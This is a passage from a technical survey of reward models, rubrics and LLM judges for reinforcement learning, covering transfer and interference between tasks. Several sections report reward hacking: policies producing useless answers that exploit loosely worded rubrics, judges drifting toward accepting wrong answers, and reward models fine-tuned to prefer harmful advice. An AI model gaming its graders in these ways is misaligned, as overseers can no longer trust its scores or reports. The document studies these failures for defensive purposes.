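A correct reference can still cause scoring errors if it lists only some of the acceptable answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people grade 141 answers to factual questions. An exact-match program accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%). A looser program that accepts any answer containing the reference rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones.

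If a reward model gives correct outputs lower scores when their wording differs from the reference answer, reinforcement learning would reward the policy for matching that wording. Suppose the policy samples four correct outputs and only two use the reference's phrasing. Training would then make those two more likely and the other two less likely, although all four are correct.

A language model scoring against a list of reference answers can recognise a paraphrase of one, but it can't tell when a correct answer is missing from the list. On 26 answers that people judged correct but the dataset's labels marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave between 0.65 and 0.78.

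Feng and colleagues give reference answers and a short note of retrieved facts to a grader called FactForm, built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The grader accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer contains a serious factual error. If there is no match, it uses the note, and it falls back on its own knowledge only when the note doesn't settle the question. The search for facts uses only the question, so the policy can't influence the evidence, whereas in GopherCite it could.

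On a fresh sample of 998 answers, 400 of which people labelled, correct answers lost an average of 0.08 points out of 1 with FactForm and 0.20 with a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. But wrong answers also scored higher with FactForm, at 0.07 instead of 0.03. Feng and colleagues designed FactForm for evaluation, where this is a good trade-off. It might be a worse one in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to produce whichever wrong answers FactForm accepts.

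### Rubrics

Some tasks have no single answer to serve as a reference. A doctor's reply to a patient can be good in many ways, but one can still list what it should contain. A rubric does this, usually with points attached to each entry, and a judge decides which entries the output meets. One common scoring rule is

score = (points of all entries met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a rubric for a refund reply gives 5 points for stating the 30-day limit, 3 for telling the customer that the purchase qualifies, and −6 for inventing a fee. A reply that meets the first two entries scores 8/8 = 1. If it also invents a fee, it scores 2/8 = 0.25.

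A rubric can contain facts about a particular item as well as the criterion. For example, "states the time limit clearly" is part of the criterion, while "says that this purchase qualifies" contains a fact about the item. Someone has to work out such facts for each prompt, just as they would a reference answer.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for a third purpose, to show the judge which errors a policy tends to make. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 200 verifiably wrong solutions from the policy, each with the correct solution where there was one. For each wrong solution, it described the error, assigned a keyword and wrote instructions for recognising the error. When the judge scores a new solution, it picks the keywords that apply and checks only for the errors filed under them. The solution gets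 0 if the judge finds any of those errors and 1 otherwise.

The policy had 4 billion parameters, and the judge was Amazon's Nova Lite. The table gives accuracy on 340 competition mathematics problems:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5.5% |
| Judge without the rubric | 10.5% |
| Judge with the rubric | 15.2% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 16.1% |

The judge with the rubric came close to matching a checker that had the correct answer to each of the 1,400 training problems, even though the judge had no information specific to any of those problems. A list of likely errors seems to have made up for much of what the judge couldn't work out, which fits the idea that error examples matter most when a judge can't reliably solve the problem.

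The evidence is thin, though. The lead over the plain judge is about 16 problems out of 340, and Weir and colleagues report each policy's best score during training, which favours lucky runs. The rubric reward also worked best with an added penalty on very short outputs. The policy had first trained on 1,600 problems with their solutions, so it relied on more than 200 human-supplied answers in total. On software problems, the rubric raised the share solved from 0% to 2.5%, or 2 problems out of 80.

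In a separate test, rubrics of about 250 entries helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the judge, catch more wrong solutions in mathematics, software and chemical engineering, but it also rejected more correct ones. A long list of possible errors gives a judge many chances to report an error that the solution doesn't contain.

Writing a rubric for every prompt is slow work for experts, so developers often have a language model do it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, tested how easily a policy could exploit such rubrics. They generated medical tasks with rubrics and had one model write two answers to each task. It wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and another meant to be as useless as possible while still scoring well. They called a rubric hackable unless the honest answer scored at least 0.20 points higher,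 and nearly 99% of the rubrics were hackable. That figure includes rubrics under which the honest answer won by a smaller margin.

About a third of the exploits contained wrong statements that no rubric entry penalised. Another third took advantage of loosely worded entries. For example, an entry that begins "mentions that" can give full points to an answer that names the topic and adds nothing useful.

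Dai and colleagues repaired the rubrics before training on them, in up to two rounds. In each round, a model proposed new entries, and the repair step kept only positive entries that the honest answer alone met and negative entries that the useless answer alone met. They also used the exploits to rewrite the instructions for generating later tasks and rubrics.

On 525 tasks written by physicians, a 27-billion-parameter policy scored 37.4 before training, 39.2 after training on unrepaired rubrics and 51.6 after training with the full method. Repair accounts for only part of the gain. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, the full method beat unrepaired rubrics by 10.9 points. A version that kept improving its tasks and rubrics from training feedback, but didn't try to exploit them, scored 2.7 points below the full method, so the adversarial part accounts for about a quarter of the gain at that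 size.

The 27-billion-parameter policy was trained only on medical data, but it also scored 6.6 points higher than the untrained model on finance and law tasks. This suggests it learned something about answering expert questions in general, or about satisfying rubrics, which the finance and law benchmark also uses.

### Letting the judge search

A judge with a search tool can look up the facts itself, so nobody has to prepare a reference or a rubric. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained judges with 4 and 7 billion parameters to do this for long answers to questions about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine. The judge reads a question and two answers, decides what to look up, and reads the results. It repeats the search until it is ready to choose the better answer.

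The judge was trained by reinforcement learning on about 27,000 pairs of answers. To make each pair, a language model wrote a question based on a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document was labelled as the better one. The judge received a reward when its verdict matched the label, and a bonus if it had also chosen a suitable tool. If the bonus had not depended on a correct verdict, the judge could have earned it while judging badly.

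| Judge | Search tools? | Trained on these pairs? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | No | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | No | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No | 63.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B | No | No | 54.2% |
| RM-R1, 7B | No | Yes | 68.0% |
| OpenReward, 7B | Yes | Yes | 91.3% |

Search tools alone added 2 to 9 points for the four large models tested, and training without search added 14 points for RM-R1. Combining search with training did far better than either alone. This seems to mean that a small judge has to learn how to search, much as Su and colleagues' small judge had to learn how to compare.

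But the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, and the labels record which answer was written with a document. An answer written without the document may be just as accurate. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the answer written with the document only 33% of the time, well below chance, which suggests those answers were not plainly better. The trained judges may have partly learned to recognise the style of answers based on a document. RM-R1's improvement also suggests this, because RM-R1 could not look anything up.

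On two existing preference benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, and the best of the other trained judges averaged 78.1%. Both have 7 billion parameters, but the other judge was trained on about 15 times as much data. The benchmarks contain mostly shorter answers, where search may be less useful, so OpenReward's advantage could be larger on long factual reports. Hu and colleagues also report that policies improved when trained on outputs OpenReward selected.

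Search can't supply a private refund policy or a customer's purchase date unless the developer gives the judge access to the shop's own records.

### The policy's own probability as the reward

With a reference answer available, a developer can even do without a separate judge. *RLPR* (2025), short for reinforcement learning with reference probability reward, takes the reward from the policy itself. The policy writes its reasoning z and an answer. The method then puts the reference answer in place of the policy's answer and measures how probable the policy finds each of its n tokens:

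reward = (1/n) · Σ p(aᵢ | x, z, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) − the same average without z

The subtraction removes credit for answers that the policy would give a high probability even without reasoning. Tim's problem can illustrate this, with made-up probabilities and the reference "34 dollars" treated as two tokens. After correct reasoning, the policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.96, an average of 0.93. After the reasoning that overlooks "each", it gives them 0.04 and 0.96, an average of 0.50. If the average with no reasoning is 0.45, the rewards are 0.48 and 0.05, so training favours the correct reasoning. The method averages the probabilities because multiplying them would let a single unexpected word in a long reference bring the reward close to zero.

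This avoids running a judge and gives a graded reward for answers in words, which a rule-based checker handles badly. It also makes the reward more dependent on the reference than a good judge would be. A policy that reaches a valid answer missing from the reference will give the reference a low probability, with no judge to recognise that both are right. If the reference gives the triangle's area as 0, the method will reward any reasoning that makes 0 look likely.

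## Transfer and interference between tasks

A developer with no reward data for a new task may have plenty for an old one. The old data help if there is transfer, which means that training a judge on one task makes it better at judging another. A developer with data for both tasks also has to worry about interference, which means that a judge trained on both becomes worse at one of them than a judge trained on that task alone. Data can fail to transfer without interfering. For example, mathematics data might not improve a judge of legal reasoning, but might also do no harm when combined with the legal data.

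### Mathematics judges on 14 subjects

Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are a good test of transfer because developers have trained most of them on mathematics alone. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several on up to 150 college-level multiple-choice questions from each of 14 subjects. They generated many solutions to each question with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose an answer by weighted voting, where each solution's weight was the lowest score the reward model gave to any of its steps.

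Suppose three solutions answer "A" with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer "B" with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A plain majority picks A, but the weighted vote picks B by 1.7 to 0.7. If the scores had nothing to do with correctness, weighting would make little difference on average, so the gain over a plain majority measures what the judge adds. The table shows this gain, in percentage points, for two mathematics-trained models with 16 solutions per question:

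| Subject | Plain majority | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20% | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | −0.13 | +0.34 |

Mathematics training carried over to physics and chemistry, where solutions involve a lot of calculation, but hardly at all to the humanities.

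Zeng and colleagues then trained VersaPRM, a model with 8 billion parameters, on solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, it gained 7.9 points over plain majority voting, compared with 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in their main comparison. The law test has only 145 questions, so 7.9 points is about 11 questions. VersaPRM's training data also included law questions from the same collection, so its gain shows that law data help in law and is not an example of transfer. The evidence about transfer comes from the mathematics models, which added little in law.

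Labeling the law data also required facts about each item. Llama-3.1-70B was given the correct answer and marked the first wrong step, if any, in each of about 84,000 solutions. A manual check suggested that about 75% of its labels were right. When the researchers removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, the model's agreement with the researchers on solutions it had previously labeled fully correct fell from 83% to 7%.

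To test whether VersaPRM had learned only the format of these multiple-choice questions, Zeng and colleagues trained one model on the mathematics part of their data and another on a random mixture of the same size. The model trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics. It also did slightly better in mathematics despite being trained on far fewer mathematics solutions, which is evidence against interference as well.

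### Judging whether a step follows

*ContextPRM* (2025) aimed for more transfer from the same solutions and 8-billion-parameter starting model as VersaPRM. While VersaPRM reads the whole solution up to the step it is scoring, ContextPRM reads only the question, the previous step and the current step, and learns to predict whether the current step is a sound continuation. GPT-4o-mini relabelled the data to match, and in 43% of solutions it marked an error earlier than the original label did or where the original label had none.

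In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM gained 6.5 points over a plain majority vote, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM. The new input format and the new labels each added only about 1 point alone but 4.3 points together. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM.

Models trained with this method on a single subject and tested on all of them provide more direct evidence about transfer. Training on psychology alone gave an average gain of 3.6 points, philosophy 3.4, health 2.9, physics 1.7 and history 1.2. The three best results exceed the 2.7 points that *ContextPRM* reports in this comparison for VersaPRM, which was trained on data from every subject.

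The paper's explanation is that psychology and philosophy teach the logic of an argument, which is much the same everywhere, while history and physics mostly teach facts. That may be partly right, but one of the paper's own success cases doesn't fit it well. The question was which vitamin the body needs for the beta-oxidation of fatty acids, and the solution gave biotin instead of the correct answer, riboflavin. ContextPRM gave the false step a score of 0.01, and VersaPRM gave it 0.98. The error is in the step's biochemistry, not its logic, so a judge needs to know some biochemistry to reject it. Llama's pretraining probably supplied the fact, and the new training may have made the model better at using knowledge it already had.

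The poor result for physics has another possible cause. The starting model had already trained on 800,000 labelled steps of mathematics, so physics solutions may have contained few errors that were new to it.

### From mathematics to code

Mathematics training does much better when the new task is choosing between programs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained two process reward models from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one on mathematics and one on code. Each then picked the best of eight programs by a 7-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on four programming benchmarks:

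| Benchmark | Majority vote | Mathematics-trained judge | Code-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| MBPP+ | 73.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 50.7 | 54.2 | 52.3 |

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two larger policies. Over all 12 comparisons, the mathematics-trained judge was ahead in eight, the code-trained judge in two, and they tied in two.

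The code-trained judge may have been a weak specialist, though. The mathematics data drew on a large set of human step labels, while language models wrote and labelled the reasoning in the code data. If the code labels were worse, a code-trained judge with better labels might have beaten the mathematics-trained judge instead of only matching it.

Transfer also appears to work in the opposite direction. *CodeScaler* (2026) compares a reward model trained only on code with an 8-billion-parameter general model from the Skywork family on RM-Bench. The code-trained model scored higher on code (76.9 against 73.6), chat (83.0 against 80.6) and mathematics (79.9 against 75.0), with its largest lead in mathematics.

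Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, got a more mixed result with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. All their models trained on chat, mathematics and code, and some also had step-by-step labels for the mathematics problems. Those labels helped with mathematics at both sizes. On programming problems they helped only the smaller model, and on graduate-level science questions they helped only the larger one. This reversal is probably mostly noise, so the safest reading is that the step labels did little outside mathematics. But these models had already learned from labelled code, so mathematics had less to add than in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

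### Shared errors and what the base model knows

Two conditions explain most of these results. Training on task A helps a judge on task B if the policy makes similar kinds of error on both tasks and the base model already has the facts that B requires. Arithmetic slips, skipped cases and steps that contradict earlier ones occur in mathematics, physics and code. A solution to a law question may instead go wrong by saying that a spoken agreement to sell land is binding, which it usually isn't in the United States, and a judge can't learn that rule from training on algebra.

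Chen and colleagues looked for evidence of shared patterns by comparing how strongly the policy's parameters responded to different solutions. Mathematics and code solutions that the judges had picked were more similar on this measure (30.95) than solutions in general (26.75). Going back to check earlier work was one habit that seemed to score well. The measurement is consistent with shared patterns, but it can't show that the similarity caused the transfer.

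The clearest case of a reward model applying a criterion from one subject to others comes from an experiment that trained models to rate harmful advice higher. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two strong 8-billion-parameter reward models on 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful advice labelled as better. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home repairs. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards, it did so in 88% of pairs when trained on medicine and 98% when trained on finance.

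A thousand preference pairs about medicine can't have taught the model which advice about wiring a house is dangerous. The base model must already have been able to recognise dangerous advice, and the new labels changed only which answer was scored higher. This kind of transfer needs very little data because training only has to supply the criterion for scoring answers.

The explanation also predicts that a base model with narrow knowledge will make a poor general judge. Zeng and colleagues found this when they trained models on the data from all 14 subjects: the one built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, did worse than the one built on Llama.

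We still lack an experiment that separates the two conditions. Chen and colleagues' judges had 72 billion parameters and Zeng and colleagues' had 8 billion, so the success in code and the failure in law may be partly due to size. Testing a mathematics-trained judge of 72 billion parameters on law questions would help to settle this. If it did well, the smaller judges probably lacked knowledge of law, but if it still added nothing, the kinds of error would be the more likely reason.

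### From easy problems to hard ones

Transfer can also fail within a subject when a judge trained on easy problems has to score solutions to hard ones, because the errors may differ even though the criterion is the same. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, located the first wrong step in 22,000 failed solutions to mathematics problems and found that it came earlier when the problem was harder. They had expected this because people tend to choose the right method for an easy problem and make a calculation error late in the solution, but often go wrong near the start of a hard one.

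If language models fail in the same way, a judge trained on easy problems will mostly have seen slips late in a solution and had little practice at recognising a bad approach. This is an inference, because Sun and colleagues measured where the errors were but not what kind they were. They weighted their training set towards the two hardest of five levels, each of which supplied twice as many problems as any easier level.

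A judge also needs more computation for harder problems. A judge that has learned every typical error can still fail on a problem it can't solve, as GPT-4o often did on JudgeBench. Easy-to-hard transfer should therefore work best when the judge can solve the hard problems itself or has a reference answer.

A judge trained on a weak policy's errors may also help a stronger one. VersaPRM was trained on solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues used it to choose among 16 law solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and saw a slight improvement over simple majority voting. Some of the errors must have been similar enough for the judge to detect, although the test was small and covered only one subject.

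### When two tasks pull the weights apart

Interference has a simple mathematical form. Let L_A and L_B be a judge's losses on two tasks, and g_A and g_B their gradients, which are lists of numbers saying how each loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Joint training takes a small step of size η against the weighted sum λ_A · g_A + λ_B · g_B. The loss on task A then changes by approximately

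change in L_A ≈ −η · ( λ_A · ‖g_A‖² + λ_B · ⟨g_A, g_B⟩ )

The first term in the brackets is the progress that A's own data produce. The second contains the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the inner product is positive, B's data help with A. If it is negative, they slow progress on A, and when the second term outweighs the first, the step makes the model worse at A.

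In a judge with only two parameters, the gradient might be (2, 1) for mathematics and (−3, 2) for safety, with η = 0.01 and both weights equal to 1. The inner product of the gradients is then 2 × (−3) + 1 × 2 = −4, and ‖g‖² is 5 for mathematics and 13 for safety.

| Step | Change in mathematics loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics data only | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| Safety data only | +0.04 | −0.13 |
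| Both, equal weights | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Both, safety weighted double | +0.03 | −0.22 |

With equal weights, both losses fall, but the mathematics loss falls only a fifth as much as it would with mathematics alone. Doubling the weight on safety makes the model worse at mathematics, even though the gradients haven't changed. The result therefore depends on the balance of the data as well as the conflict between the tasks.

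A negative inner product between two tasks' gradients shows that the tasks conflict for one step from one set of weights. A different set of weights might still do both tasks well.

Tasks don't always conflict. *Where and What to Reward?* found that policies trained by reinforcement learning on chat prompts, scored by a reward model, did nearly as well in mathematics as policies trained on mathematics with a rule-based checker. The reverse didn't hold, because the checker's rewards soon stopped improving open-ended answers. This result concerns policies, not judges, but it suggests that training on one task can help with another without an equal benefit in the other direction.

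Training on tasks one after the other can also cause interference. As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the same reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as better. Afterwards, the model scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of test pairs, up from 0%, and in 22% of the medical pairs. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful answers shrank from 37 to 3.

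### Three specialists against one joint judge

The most detailed comparison of separate and joint training is *RM-OPD*, published in October 2026 by Su and colleagues. They collected 74,086 preference pairs, about 25,000 each in mathematics, code and safety. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, they used reinforcement learning to train one judge on each domain and a fourth on all three. Each judge reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better one. Its reward depends only on whether the verdict is correct and properly formatted.

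They also distilled the three specialists into one judge, training it on the specialists' token-by-token feedback on its own critiques. The table gives accuracy for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each specialist is tested only on its own domain.

| Judge | JudgeBench, mathematics | JudgeBench, code | JudgeBench, average | Average of 16 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 60.3% | 57.9% | 66.3% |
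| Three specialists | 77.8% | 61.6% | 69.7% | 77.4% |
| One judge, trained jointly | 62.2% | 53.4% | 57.8% | 71.5% |
| One judge, distilled from the specialists | 75.6% | 63.0% | 69.3% | 75.4% |

On JudgeBench, joint training did not change the average, as accuracy rose in mathematics and fell in code. But these figures come from only 90 mathematics pairs and 73 code pairs. The joint judge got 14 fewer mathematics pairs and 6 fewer code pairs right than the specialists. On the more reliable average over 16 test sets, with about 35,000 items in all, the specialists' lead is half as large, at 6.0 points. With a different base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the lead was 2.4 points, and the distilled judge beat the specialists by 1.0 point.

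Su and colleagues attribute the joint judge's losses partly to conflicting gradients, citing how accuracy changed as they added domains. The rows below show RewardBench scores with the DeepSeek base. They are cumulative, so the last row is the judge trained on all the domains.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
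| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

The same table shows both transfer and interference. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by 4.8 points, in line with Chen and colleagues' finding, but lowered accuracy on safety by 3.0 points. Adding code and then safety to the training lowered accuracy on mathematics by 3.8 points.

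On a wider average across four benchmarks, adding code raised the mathematics score from 83.9% to 84.7%, and only adding safety lowered it, to 81.8%. This may be because mathematics and code share kinds of error, while safety needs a different criterion. In one test case, a user asked for the best way to "destroy" an opponent at chess. The jointly trained judge preferred the answer that refused, while the distilled judge preferred the one that gave chess advice.

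Interference doesn't seem to explain all of the 5.2-point gap between the mathematics specialist and the joint judge. The specialist averaged 86.9% on those four benchmarks, but the run used as the starting point for adding domains, which also trained only on mathematics, reached 83.9%. Interference can't have caused this 3.0-point difference, which is more than half of the full gap, because neither judge had trained on another domain. The cause may be the length of the runs, their settings or chance.

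The balance of tokens between tasks explains some of the rest. Critiques of mathematics answers are long, and they made up 63% of the tokens the judge generated, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. If every token counts equally, mathematics gets most of the weight even when each task has the same number of prompts. Su and colleagues corrected for this when they trained the distilled judge. Without the correction, its accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety, and almost the same on mathematics.

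The comparison between the distilled judge and the joint judge is not quite even. During distillation, the specialists' prompts included written criteria, such as an instruction to work the problem out before comparing the answers, which the joint judge never received. With the DeepSeek base, the criteria added 1.7 points on average over 12 test sets. The distilled judge led the joint judge by 3.3 points on the same sets, so roughly half of its lead came from the criteria and the other half from the rest of the method.

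### Very small judges

A larger gap appears in much smaller models. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained judges with 150 million and 400 million parameters on chat, reasoning and safety preferences. The scores are for RewardBench:

| Judge | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| One joint model, 400M | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
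| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

The three large specialists lead the joint model by 10.8 points, but they have 1.2 billion parameters between them. The small specialists have 450 million in total, close to the size of the joint model, and lead it by 2.8 points. So most of the advantage disappears when the total number of parameters is about equal. The larger gap is the relevant one for a developer who needs a judge for only one task, because that developer doesn't need the other two specialists.

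The tuning may also have favoured the specialists. Pan tuned each one's settings separately, and the best reasoning judge used a form of fine-tuning that changes relatively few parameters. The joint model had to use one set of settings for every task, and its biggest shortfall was in reasoning.

This is a small workshop study, and its scores aren't comparable with most others on RewardBench. Pan's models are given both answers together and choose between them, while the benchmark's official procedure for reward models scores each answer separately. Both the specialists and the joint models work this way, so the difference in procedure doesn't explain the gap between them. But it makes the result weaker evidence about scalar reward models, which score each answer without the other as input.

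### Merging models instead of mixing data

If joint training causes trouble, a developer could train models separately and then combine their weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, did this with models built on Llama-2, which has 7 billion parameters and is now several generations old. They took a reward model trained on general preferences and a language model fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, and averaged each pair of matching parameters:

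merged = 0.35 · (mathematics model) + 0.65 · (reward model)

A parameter with the value 0.8 in the mathematics model and 0.4 in the reward model becomes 0.54. The final scoring layer comes from the reward model alone.

Accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench rose from 68.2% to 85.2% without any new preference pairs in mathematics. Accuracy on code rose from 78.9% to 84.1%, while the scores for safety and difficult chat fell by 1 to 3 points. Merging in a mathematics model and a code model together also raised accuracy on mathematics to 85.2% and on code to 83.0%. Choosing the weight of 0.35 required a small set of labelled pairs, but fine-tuning the reward model directly on such a set raised the mathematics score by only half a point.

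Pan also tried averaging weights, across the three specialist judges, and couldn't get a model that did well in every domain. She gives no figures, and the two experiments differ in several ways, including greatly in size. The most important difference may be that Lin and colleagues' merged model had only one criterion, which came from the reward model, while the mathematics model contributed knowledge of the subject. Pan was averaging three judges that had each learned a different criterion, and the average of three criteria needn't be a useful one. This explanation would fit the results on transfer, which depended heavily on knowledge in the base model, but nobody has tested it directly.

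### Is it narrowness or the way joint training works?

A specialist might do better because all its capacity goes to one task, or because it avoids the problems of joint training. The best evidence on this point is the distilled judge in *RM-OPD*, which has 7 billion parameters, as many as each specialist, and judges all three domains. It recovered two thirds of the specialists' lead over the joint judge with one base model and outperformed the specialists with the other. If capacity were the limit, it should have done about as badly as the joint judge, so most of the specialists' advantage at this size seems to come from how the joint judge was trained.

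The most likely cause is a combination of sparse rewards and poor balance. In joint reinforcement learning, the judge gets a single reward for an entire critique, and it will often be right by luck because there are only two possible verdicts. This weak signal does little to teach the judge that mathematics and safety require different checks. Distillation, by contrast, gives a signal on every token. VersaPRM's training also provided frequent feedback, with a label on each step, and training on a mixture of subjects gave slightly better results in mathematics than training on the same amount of mathematics alone. This suggests that mixing tasks is not harmful in itself.

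Capacity may still matter for very small judges. Pan's joint model, with 400 million parameters, did worse than three models with 150 million each, though she didn't try distillation, which might have closed the gap. Su and colleagues tested no models larger than 7 billion parameters. A bigger model has more capacity to keep tasks separate, so interference may well be weaker in the judges that leading developers use in late 2026, but these experiments can't confirm that.

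Distillation also takes more training than a joint run, because it needs one run for each of the three specialists and a fourth to combine them. A developer with a single task gains nothing from the extra runs, and training one specialist is simpler.

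## How narrow and general reward models hold up during reinforcement learning

The comparisons of specialist and joint judges used fixed test sets, so every judge scored the same outputs. In reinforcement learning, the outputs change as the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs unlike any in the test sets. This distribution shift can erase an advantage that a judge had on the test sets.

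### What a few false acceptances cost

Suppose a policy solves 10% of a set of hard problems, and a judge rewards 95% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rewards 95 of the 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 68% of the rewarded answers are correct. A second judge that rewards the same share of correct answers but only 1% of wrong ones would reward 9 wrong answers, and about 91% of its rewarded answers would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two judges would score 95% and 97%, even though the first rewards five times as many wrong answers.

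Now suppose both judges always accept one kind of wrong answer, which is at first too rare to affect their test scores much. Training makes it more common. If it grows to 20% of the policy's outputs while the policy still solves 10% of the problems, only 29% of the answers the first judge rewards are correct, compared with 31% for the second, so the second judge has almost no advantage left.

Hard problems make this worse because GRPO compares each output with others for the same prompt. If a judge accepts six of eight outputs, each accepted output gets a weight of about 0.6. If it accepts only one, that output gets about 2.6. On a hard problem, a wrongly accepted output is often the only one accepted, so it has a large effect on the policy.

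### Over-optimisation and the amount of data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic account of how this develops. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. Because the gold model could score any output, they could see when the proxy's score and the "true" quality parted. For best-of-n selection, the gain in the gold score followed

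gain = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected outputs have drifted from the original policy's. (The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty.) The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5, although the proxy's score is still rising.

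That study found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

Once drift K exceeds about log M, more drift brings no true improvement, because the data can't show which of the more unusual outputs are good. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve using the square root of log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains. For the smallest proxy, a curve using log M itself fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. By the formula, going from 600 to 300,000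 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40% and doubles the useful amount of drift.

The full formula replaces M with pM, where p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. This may favour narrow reward models. If only 1% of a general dataset is relevant to a task, 100,000 general comparisons support about as much drift as 1,000 comparisons from the task itself. The experiments did not test this inference from the formula, because they used a single mixture of prompts and selected among outputs instead of training a policy.

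### General judges that accept more and more

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the drift in actual reinforcement learning. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, the grade-school problems. General language models judged whether each final answer was correct, without seeing the reference answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the correct answers before training. The table gives results for the smaller policy:

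| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The three judges in the middle started within two points of one another and ended 13 points apart, so the initial error rate only roughly predicted the final result.

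The short training run may explain some of this. Even when Wang rewarded true correctness, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy didn't measurably improve. The larger policy is a better test because rewarding true correctness raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, but no judge produced an average gain above 4 points at any stage. The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one accepted by the 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

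A stronger judge can let a policy keep improving for longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric judge peaked at step 200 with a score of 0.293, while one trained with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when the run ended. Between 15% and 28% of the rubric points the stronger judge newly credited during training were undeserved, but that share didn't grow.

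### A reward model borrowed from a related task

A developer without data for a new task might use a reward model trained for a related one. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) tested this on safety in *Targeting Misalignment*, using a dataset that sorts harmful requests into 19 categories. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy on seven categories and a 1-billion-parameter reward model on eight, with only one category in common.

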